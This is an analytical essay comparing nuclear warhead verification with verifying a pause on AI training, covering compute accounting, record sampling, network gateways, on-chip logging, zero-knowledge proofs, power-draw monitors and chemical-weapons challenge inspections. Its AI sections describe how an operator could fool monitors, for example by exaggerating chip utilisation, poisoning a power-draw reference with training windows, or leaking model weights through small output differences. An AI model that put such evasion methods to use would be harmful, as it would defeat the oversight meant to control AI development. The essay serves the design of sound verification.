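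Testing many warheads together saves time. If the host presents a reference and 25 other objects, one of them fake, it also supplies 26 sets of detectors, one of them prepared to match the fake. The inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of pairing that set with the fake, so the host would be caught 96% of the time. Faking all 25 objects gives the same odds, because the one set prepared for a real warhead would have to end up behind the reference. Imperfect measurements raise the host's chances of escaping. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues calculate in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that, with ten objects including the reference, the host could escape 10% of the time if the measurement caught every mismatch and 19% if it missed one in ten.

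Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because the totals for a fake show how it differs from a genuine warhead. An honest mistake can do the same. A panel of American weapons-laboratory experts reviewed the protocol in 2014, and *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways this could happen. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the bare preload and therefore the whole secret image. If an object stood slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the totals.

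The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector can't tell which position each total came from. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), the two sides photograph the detectors but don't develop the film. The host checks the detectors in private and, if nothing has gone wrong, lets the inspector count the bubbles and compare them with the photographs. The film prevents the host from secretly changing the result.

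### What the experiments have shown

The first evidence came from simulations. Glaser and colleagues modelled a host replacing the tungsten rings in a non-nuclear test object with lead rings of the same size. When the test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect more than 99% of the fakes. Inspectors would remeasure any object that failed.

In 2016 Philippe and colleagues tested the method with real neutrons. Their stand-in for a warhead was an arrangement of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They added up ten exposures for each arrangement to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The genuine arrangement passed with a p-value of 0.47, meaning that random noise alone would produce a deviation at least this large 47% of the time. Three fakes failed, with p-values of 3 ×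 10⁻¹⁶ or less. One was a mirror image of the original, one had an extra steel cube and one was missing a steel cube.

The fourth fake, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. Its p-value was 0.013, so a genuine object would look at least this suspicious about once in 77 tests. An inspector with a strict limit on false alarms would have accepted it, and Philippe and colleagues recommend repeating the test in such cases. They used honest preloads throughout, so the experiment tested the measurement but not the inspector's random choice, which still rests on theory.

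The bigger problem is that fast neutrons pass through most heavy metals in much the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) warn in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that a host could therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with depleted uranium or reactor-grade plutonium. Glaser and Goldston had proposed adding measurements with slower neutrons, which in their simulations could distinguish plutonium containing 94% plutonium-239 from plutonium containing 81%.

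Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead used nuclear resonance fluorescence. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at particular energies and re-emits them. If an object contains a lot of uranium-238, few gamma rays at that isotope's energies reach a foil behind it, so the uranium in the foil emits fewer gamma rays. The host makes the foil and keeps its thickness secret. The inspector sees only the combined effect of the object and the foil, and checks whether it is the same for the reference and the test object.

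The experiment used plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic to represent the genuine warhead, and most of the fakes used lead with nearly the same mass per unit area instead of uranium. In three comparisons, the all-lead fakes differed from the reference by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. A fake with only half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. The genuine object differed by 1.7 when measured again the next day, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have caught every fake and cleared the genuine object, but a threshold of 5 would have missed the partial fake.

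Each measurement took about an hour, but a real warhead is much thicker than these objects and would take several orders of magnitude longer with the same equipment. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium warhead in 15 to 20 minutes from each angle, and the most difficult plutonium design in about five hours.

In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Engel and Danagoulian used slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at particular energies. They worked out each neutron's energy by timing its flight over about 15 metres. The host's secret filter again hid the object's exact composition. A cylinder of 90% molybdenum and 10% tungsten by length represented weapons-grade plutonium. With measurements of about five minutes, they could distinguish it from cylinders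 with 50% and 90% tungsten.

They also tested a geometric hoax, a rectangular block with the same thickness of each metal as the cylinder. It passed from the front, with a p-value of 0.42, but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. A genuine cylinder passed from all three angles. Turning an object around its centre would not expose every fake. Two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different diameters could look the same from every angle, so inspectors would also have to shift objects sideways.

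The explosives around a pit absorb or scatter nearly all slow neutrons, so the host would have to take the warhead apart first and present only the pit. Engel and Danagoulian also do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge. The inspector can estimate how much material the object and filter contain together, which sets an upper limit on the amount in the object. In their calculations, a filter with 1.8 kg of plutonium raises this limit well above the amount needed for a bomb, so the inspector learns nothing useful from it.

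These experiments used harmless or mildly radioactive stand-ins, and any method would need trials on real weapons before a treaty could depend on it. Later work at Princeton moved closer to weapons materials. Glaser (2020), in *Monitoring Regimes & Technologies for All-Warhead Agreements*, reports that a revised system with 48 bubble detectors can detect the substitution of 500 grams of uranium-235.

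### Where the reference comes from

All of these methods compare one object with another, so they depend on the reference being a real warhead. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). But Marleau and colleagues point out that if all the objects match, they could all be empty containers. In the four-detector example, an empty container with no preload would also produce 1,000 everywhere. The panel suggested letting inspectors bring their own object that should fail, to prove that the equipment is measuring something. That would expose a sham measurement, but it wouldn't show that the reference was a warhead.

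The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a missile that is ready for use. Inspectors would arrive at a missile base unannounced and choose a warhead at random. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that the warhead should be genuine because a country's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. Inspectors and hosts would then seal the warhead and guard it together on the way to the dismantlement site.

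A host that expected such a visit could have put fakes on some missiles. Hecla and Danagoulian, like the panel, therefore suggest taking several warheads from different missiles and comparing them. If inspectors take three warheads and one missile in ten carries a fake, the chance that all three are fakes is 0.1%. If half the missiles carry fakes, that chance rises to 12.5%, but there is a 75% chance that the three include both real and fake warheads, which the comparison should reveal. To have a good chance of success, the host would have to put fakes on most of its missiles and give up much of its deterrent.

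I find no comparable assurance for a warhead type that exists only in storage, since the host loses nothing by keeping fakes there.

The reference must also be present at every later comparison, so a single lapse in guarding it would undermine all the results that follow. Vavrek and colleagues leave the choice of reference open because it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its warheads.

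### Proving identity and proving absence

Even a perfect comparison with a perfect reference only proves that the object in the container is a warhead of a certain type. Suppose a state has 1,500 warheads, declares 1,000 and agrees to dismantle 500. It could present 500 genuine warheads, pass every test and still have 500 undeclared ones. Glaser and Goldston list hidden warheads as a separate problem, very important but outside the scope of their protocol. Proofs of training have the same limit, because they can verify a declared training run but can't rule out undeclared ones.

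Ruling out hidden warheads requires a complete inventory and custody records that track each warhead from storage to dismantlement. Inspectors can attach tags with unique numbers to declared warheads and put seals on their containers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state show that its records comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive details of its operations. However, the proofs can't reveal a warhead that the state left out of its records.

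At a site that inspectors can visit, it is sometimes easier to confirm that an object is not a warhead than to confirm that it is one. Glaser describes a system in which inspectors accept every object that the host declares as a warhead and examine only the others, to confirm that they are not warheads. Inspectors need only simple radiation detectors and no information barrier, although they first have to check whether a container has thick shielding that could hide the radiation. However, the host could declare dummies as warheads, later send them for dismantlement and keep the real weapons. Template comparisons can catch this kind of cheating.

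## Checking what AI chips computed without reading the secrets

Inspectors can use a template comparison to check what is in one container on one day. The verifier of an AI pause has to find out what thousands of chips did in every hour of the year, and the chips' owner won't want to hand over the models, the code or the users' conversations. As in the warhead protocol, the operator of a data centre can commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, and only a short answer needs to leave the data centre. It is harder to make sure that the records cover everything the chips did.

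### Accounting for the chip-hours

Suppose inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre. The chips' time over a month then adds up like this:

number of chips × time = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

The verifier subtracts idle time and declared work from the total chip time, and wants the remainder to be too small for a violation. Idle time is fairly easy to check, because an electricity meter on each server shows when its chips are doing almost nothing. Declared work is harder to check. If the operator declares that its chips produced a billion answers from a certain model, the verifier has to work out how many chip-hours that should have taken.

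*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to add up what each customer has computed:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, is the weak point of the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and programming. In one of their versions of compute accounting, the verifier works backwards, dividing the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and by the best utilisation that seems achievable to get the number of chip-hours that the declared work can explain.

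A small error in the assumed utilisation can hide a forbidden training run. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the meters show that 1.2 million of these were idle, and the operator declares inference that took 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, that work would account for all 6 million remaining chip-hours. But if the operator has secretly reached 50%, the work took only 4.8 million. The other 1.2 million active chip-hours are enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

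The verifier could assume 50% utilisation to be safe, but an honest operator who only manages 40% would seem to be hiding 1.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest monitoring the chips' physical signatures, which would probably change if the operator found a faster way to run its models. They conclude that methods that monitor chips from the outside suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

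An operator could also exaggerate its declared work, so the verifier has to check that the work took place.

### Re-running a random sample

Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues both propose checking declarations by repeating parts of the work. Combined with the hashes from Shavit's design, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operator keeps detailed records of what its chips do. For inference, these include the model, the prompts, the settings and the answers. The operator sends the verifier a hash of each segment of the records and the number of chip-hours it took.
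2. Later, the verifier picks segments at random, giving those that used more chip-hours a higher chance. The operator can no longer change them, because the hashes wouldn't match.
3. The operator delivers the chosen records to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The cluster checks the records against the hashes.
4. The cluster runs the segments again and compares the results with the recorded ones. It can also check that the work was permitted, for example that the code never changes the model's weights.
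5. Only a short verdict leaves the cluster, such as pass or fail.

The trusted cluster serves the same purpose as the information barrier in a warhead inspection, but Baker and colleagues divide the responsibility differently. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, and so can trust the verdict. The operator's side controls the room around them, where it blocks radio signals, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and limits how much information gets out. Each side therefore relies mainly on what it controls. Nobody has yet shown that two rival states would accept such a facility, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

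The chance that n random segments include at least one that is false is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for checking chips against a register, but q is now the false share of the declared chip-hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of finding a problem if 0.1% of the records are false. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records.

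A fixed limit on training makes large data centres harder to check, because the same forbidden run is a smaller share of their work. In the example above, a run of 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilisation takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 9% of the 6 million declared. About 30 checks would give a 95% chance of finding false records hiding it. In a data centre with a hundred times as many chips, the verifier would need about 3,200 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it works only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

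Re-running the same program on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, which could let a cheater alter results slightly without being caught. According to Cankaya and colleagues, inference is already exactly repeatable with many fast systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes inference repeatable for a large production model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

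Inference is also easier to sample than training. A segment of inference can be a single answer, but a segment of training runs from one checkpoint to the next and uses every chip in the run. If a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips needs at least 100 hours to repeat one segment. A ban on all training would avoid this problem, because all the declared AI work would be inference.

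A matching result doesn't prove that the operator did the work at the declared time and with the declared amount of computation. The operator may have found a way to produce passing records with less computation. Baker and colleagues therefore want the declared work to be repeatable, with no practical way to produce the records except by doing it. For training, researchers have proposed random starting weights, a random order for the data, and a test of whether the model has memorized the data it was last trained on. For inference, the verifier could ask for intermediate results as well as answers. Researchers have tested the training safeguards in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks might get around them.

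Random checks of the records can't reveal what the operator left out, just as sampling a chip register can't reveal unregistered chips. A week of unrecorded training would show up only in the accounts, either as unexplained computing time or as declared work that seems to have taken too long. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only three include re-running declared work, while seven include on-site inspectors.

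### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. If the verifier trusts the tap, the operator can no longer decide what goes into the records.

A tap would be most informative between individual chips, where training leaves clear traces because the chips have to exchange results at every step. But Baker and colleagues explain that these connections carry terabytes per second, that Nvidia's are proprietary, and that manufacturers package memory together with the chips. Adding a tap there would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the system. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, though they reveal less. Even there, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Nobody has worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared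 program.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid most of this by tapping only the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. Their proposed gateway would hash everything that goes in or out. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which go to a secure facility where a computer repeats the work. An answer that left the cluster without a matching declared computation would be a violation.

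The gateway also addresses the problem that held up information barriers for warheads, where neither side would trust a device that the other could have rigged. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, which contain no electronics and divide the light in a fibre into two copies. Each side can read the same signal on its own equipment, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes go to the verifier. The gateway needs random numbers to replace parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

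Some information could still get out. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences when it repeats an AI model's answers, the operator can use those differences to carry data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and that the operator controls every answer. If the answers were exactly repeatable, this leak would nearly disappear.

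The larger problem for a pause is that the gateway is meant to stop results from leaving and doesn't directly prevent hidden training. A state could secretly train a model, store it on the data centre's own disks, and take it out when withdrawing from the agreement. Cankaya and colleagues say that checks on how the chips are used would have to cover hidden work inside the cluster. For their design to work, inspectors would also have to ensure that results have no other way out of the building.

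Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler way to use network equipment to make large training runs impractical, without recording anything. The data centre divides its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the much larger results that chips exchange during ordinary training. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without seeing any code. How useful this is depends on the limit set on training computation. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a group of 128 H100s would take about three months to do 10²⁴ operations and 250 years to do 10²⁷. Training methods that exchange less data between groups would weaken the restriction.

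### Logging on the chip

The most complete record would come from the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that start only with approved system software, which signs a certificate for every job. Each chip also keeps a count of its certificates in memory that the operator can't alter. If the count is 500 and the operator hands over only 499 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing. The verifier would also have to confirm that the approved software was running the whole time.

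This would close the gap that random checks leave, but only if the chips are secure against their owner, who may be a government with physical access to them. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security technologies that it and AMD build into their processors for purposes like this. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

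*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready 20 hardware methods are and finds that those a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were built for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

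A pause that began soon would therefore have to do without reliable on-chip logs. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as ready to use. Ordinary electricity meters and hashes are ready too. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that ran confidential tests of AI models using existing chip security features. Cankaya and colleagues have specified their gateway in detail but still need to test it on real equipment. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Trusted clusters and a reliable way to interpret tapped traffic still need a lot of work.

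### What a zero-knowledge proof covers

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted cluster for some checks. The operator would run the calculation on its own machines and produce a proof that it was done correctly. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights.

The system by Liang and colleagues proves how well a model predicts text. The operator first commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then picks the text. If the operator knew the text in advance, it could adjust the model to do well on it. An operator that used weights other than the committed ones or made up the score would have a negligible chance of passing.

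Producing a proof is slow. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token passage took 41 to 59 seconds, and for a 13-billion-parameter model it took 131 seconds. Checking the proof took less than half a second. At the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, a chip produces 512 tokens in about a quarter of a second, so an operator could prove only a small sample of its inference.

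Proving training is much slower because the proof has to cover every step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Cryptographers call a proof system complete if an honest party can always convince the verifier. An operator could use a complete proof system and still submit an incomplete declaration, because even a fast proof would cover only the work that the operator committed to.

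Proofs could still help rule out other work if they showed how much of the chips' time the declared work took. If that work must have used 99% of a data centre's capacity, little is left for anything else. But Kimpson and colleagues note that existing proofs of useful work show only that at least the declared amount took place. They also cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation. A valid proof of a billion answers therefore doesn't establish that the chips were busy producing them, so the verifier still needs the accounts.

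### A template for a chip's electric current

Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that an inspector could look at an operator's code once, record the chips' power draw while they ran it, and afterwards only check that the power draw stayed close to the recording. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a probe clamped around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200. This test is the closest counterpart so far to a warhead template.

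Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A program learned what this work looked like from five-second windows of the recordings, without seeing any examples of training. Separate recordings determined how unusual a window had to be for the program to flag it, and an alarm went off when it flagged at least three of five consecutive windows. The classifiers in earlier studies had to learn what training looks like, so an unfamiliar disguise could fool them. To avoid Kimpson's alarm, hidden training has to look like the declared work specifically.

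On the test day, Kimpson mixed episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into the inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, typically three seconds after the training began. Forty-seven began while an earlier alarm was still on, so they are weaker evidence. In other recordings, Kimpson disguised the training in five ways, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with training in each case.

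The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, though with so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work, not that anybody trained a model. The alarm was on almost all the time when the chip did ordinary calculations unrelated to AI. Under a pause, the operator would have to declare every kind of work in advance, and inspectors would have to investigate exceptions.

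The experiment used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. It did not test any disguises adapted to this monitor, and it left out the disguise that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

### When the reference is false

The monitor's accuracy depends on the quality of the recordings it learns from. Kimpson found that some mistakes in them would soon be obvious to the verifier. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

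The verifier would not have noticed other mistakes. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold (about half an hour), the monitor no longer detected the hidden training run that most resembled inference. It also raised no extra alarms on declared work that might have revealed the problem. An honest mistake could be just as bad. When the recordings that set the threshold included idle time but the ones the program learned from did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

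A false reference warhead causes the same kind of failure, and the suggested remedies are similar. Warhead inspectors could test an object that should fail, and Kimpson recommends running some known training to see whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It didn't expose the monitor with the 18 added windows, which still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. The known training therefore has to resemble the violation that the verifier is worried about.

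Verifying AI work is in some ways harder than verifying warheads. A state that keeps fake warheads on its missiles weakens its deterrent, but an operator gives up nothing by training while the verifier records a reference. Even a small amount of training is enough to spoil it. References for AI work also go out of date. In a rough check, Kimpson made references from about four minutes of inference. On average, they flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of inference on other days. A company that changes its models often would need new recordings each time.

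Inspectors can't build their own copy of another country's warhead, but a verifier can run the declared program on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, and record the signature there. The operator then can't tamper with the recording. This method requires the signature to be the same on the operator's chips, and Kimpson didn't test whether it is.

A detailed recording of a chip's electric current may contain secrets, so checking the current isn't a zero-knowledge measurement either. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic field. The operator would probably insist that a sealed device analyse the recording and report only alarms. The two sides would then face the old problem of building a device they both trust.

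### Every chip and every hour

In theory, the confidentiality methods from warhead inspections transfer well to AI chips. The operator commits first, the verifier then chooses what to check, and the verifier learns little more than whether the check passed. Re-running a computation may even work better than comparing warheads, because the declared program determines the correct result, so the verifier doesn't need a reference object known to be genuine.

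Unlike a warhead in a sealed container, which remains a warhead, a chip can pass a check at noon and be training at one o'clock. Evidence that a data centre did no forbidden training therefore has to cover all its chips, all the time. 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, so switching off their monitors for a weekend would leave enough time. Even if the monitors cover 9,000 of the chips perfectly, the other 1,000 can reach the same total in 12 days. The safest rule is to count every unmonitored chip-hour as unexplained and add these up across all of a country's data centres, since a violator can move a half-trained model from one to another.

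With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the same 10,000 chips would have to run unmonitored for more than three years to reach it, so the verifier could tolerate ordinary breakdowns. Neither calculation includes chips missing from the register, because the verifier has no chips to meter and no operator to ask for records.

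## Inspections on demand at suspect sites

If a verifier suspects that unregistered chips are running in a particular building, inspectors have to visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for inspecting suspect sites. Any of its 193 member states can demand a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors at short notice to any site in another member state, declared or not. No state has ever demanded one, even though Syria, a member since 2013, kept undeclared chemical weapons for more than a decade.

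### From request to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out who can start an inspection and who can stop it. The accusing state must apply to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), name the site and the suspected violation, and explain what led to the suspicion. The OPCW's staff "cannot initiate any investigation" themselves, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

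The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, stops it within 12 hours. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A few allies therefore can't protect a suspect. They have more influence over the Council's other decisions on matters of substance, which need two thirds of the members in favour (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), so 14 members can block one.

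The timetable is in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table shows the slowest case the rules allow for an undeclared site when the host gets the minimum notice.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The host learns which site the inspectors want to visit |
| 12 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
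| 24 | The host must start recording which vehicles leave the site |
| 36 | The host must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits |
| 120 | The host must let the inspectors in |

The accuser proposes a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can propose a different one, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree 72 hours after inspectors reach the site. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects that Syria would have proposed a much narrower perimeter. But Part X requires the host's perimeter to include the whole of the requested one, so a host can use a dispute to keep inspectors at a distance for three days, but not to exclude a building.

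While they wait, the inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can also inspect vehicles that leave, though the host may limit what they see. They can't search people or private cars on the way out.

Once the inspectors are inside, managed access applies. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover. The treaty forbids the host to use these rights to conceal a violation, but the inspectors can't force their way in and can only report how much access they got.

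The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the inspectors' return, and the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

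Most declared facilities must open to inspectors within 39 hours of the notice. Undeclared sites, where a violator is more likely to hide something, get three times as long.

### What Syria left out

Syria denied having chemical weapons until 2013. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, under threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. International teams removed and destroyed the entire stockpile it declared, but Arias (2024) recalls in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW* that there were serious doubts about whether the declaration was complete.

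From 2014, an OPCW team examined the gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. It identified 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026. The rest involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or whose fate nobody could verify.

Other bodies investigated the attacks. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014, had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW and United Nations team took on that question in 2015, but its mandate ended in November 2017 because the Security Council could not agree to renew it, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). In 2018 the member states told the OPCW to identify the attackers itself, but only in Syria. By the end of 2024, the investigators had blamed the Syrian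 armed forces for nine attacks and the Islamic State group for three.

Syria's government refused to let the OPCW's attribution team into the country and delayed other inspectors. In January 2017 the OPCW gave ten days' notice of an inspection at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors got in more than five weeks after the notice. Greengarden points out that this was long enough to move or hide any chlorine cylinders. Another inspection, in November 2017, found nothing that broke the treaty.

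Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor has largely cooperated. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. That month they also found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. The United Nations reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those from two attacks in 2017.

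Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself" (quoted in Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious*, 2026). By September Russia was praising Syria's progress. The OPCW had by then verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had verified as destroyed since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

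Evidence also disappeared under the new government. In August 2025, former weapons experts reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo to the OPCW. The OPCW asked Syria to leave them in place, but security concerns delayed its visit. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that, according to the authorities, the cylinders were removed on 24 December and scrapped. The inspectors found parts at a scrapyard that may have come from them.

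For 12 years, the OPCW's experts correctly maintained that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, but they found the missing munitions only after the government changed. This was even though the decisions of 2013 had given them the legal right to immediate and unfettered access to any place in Syria.

### Why no state has asked

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state has requested a challenge inspection since 1997. One explanation is that states have found gentler methods. According to Trapp, the OPCW dealt with many lapses through informal clarification and technical help, which worked well until the attacks in Syria. States have also asked for less confrontational missions, for example in Britain, Germany and Malaysia.

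A second explanation is that accusers fear an inspection will find nothing. Greengarden quotes Laura Holgate, a former American official, who thought that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit the OPCW. An accuser must also explain its suspicion, which may mean revealing intelligence. It should expect little cooperation from the host, since even an innocent state will be offended by the accusation.

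Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, think states don't demand challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. The record can't confirm this, because nobody has demanded an inspection of an unprotected state either. Russia also couldn't have stopped an inspection of Syria without persuading 31 members of the Council, but it could have made sure that little happened afterwards, which would make an accusation seem pointless.

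In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France attacked three Syrian sites with more than 100 missiles, 76 of them aimed at Barzah. Greengarden argues that if they knew enough to choose these targets, they knew enough to request an inspection. That seems right, so lack of information probably doesn't explain why they didn't request one. A better explanation is that they feared inspectors would find nothing, since the OPCW had found nothing at Barzah five months earlier. A request would also have added little to the access rights that the OPCW already had and that Syria was obstructing.

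The OPCW might also have struggled to arrive on time. By May 2025, 49 of the 193 members had not given inspectors the two-year visas that the treaty requires, or an equivalent, so waiting for a visa could delay an inspection announced only twelve hours ahead. Fifty-one had not said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies they could use. The OPCW also keeps losing experienced inspectors because they can normally serve for only seven years, although it can now rehire some of them.

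### Inspections under the nuclear treaties

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it isn't satisfied with what a state has told it or with what routine inspections show. Unlike the OPCW, it doesn't have to wait for another state to make an accusation. In February 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. The request drew attention to the problem, but North Korea refused it and never let the inspectors in. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

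The nuclear test-ban treaty would let inspectors spend 60 days or longer searching up to 1,000 square kilometres for traces of an explosion. But at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would first have to vote in favour, whereas a chemical-weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote against it. No country could demand a test-ban inspection of China's Lop Nur test site in 2026, because the treaty is not yet in force.

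### A data centre with five days' notice

If a pause had the same inspection rules as the Chemical Weapons Convention, a violator would have 120 hours between notice and access. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, roughly 2,300 H100s could start and finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in that time. A more cautious violator would stop a run already under way as soon as the notice arrived and spend the time removing evidence.

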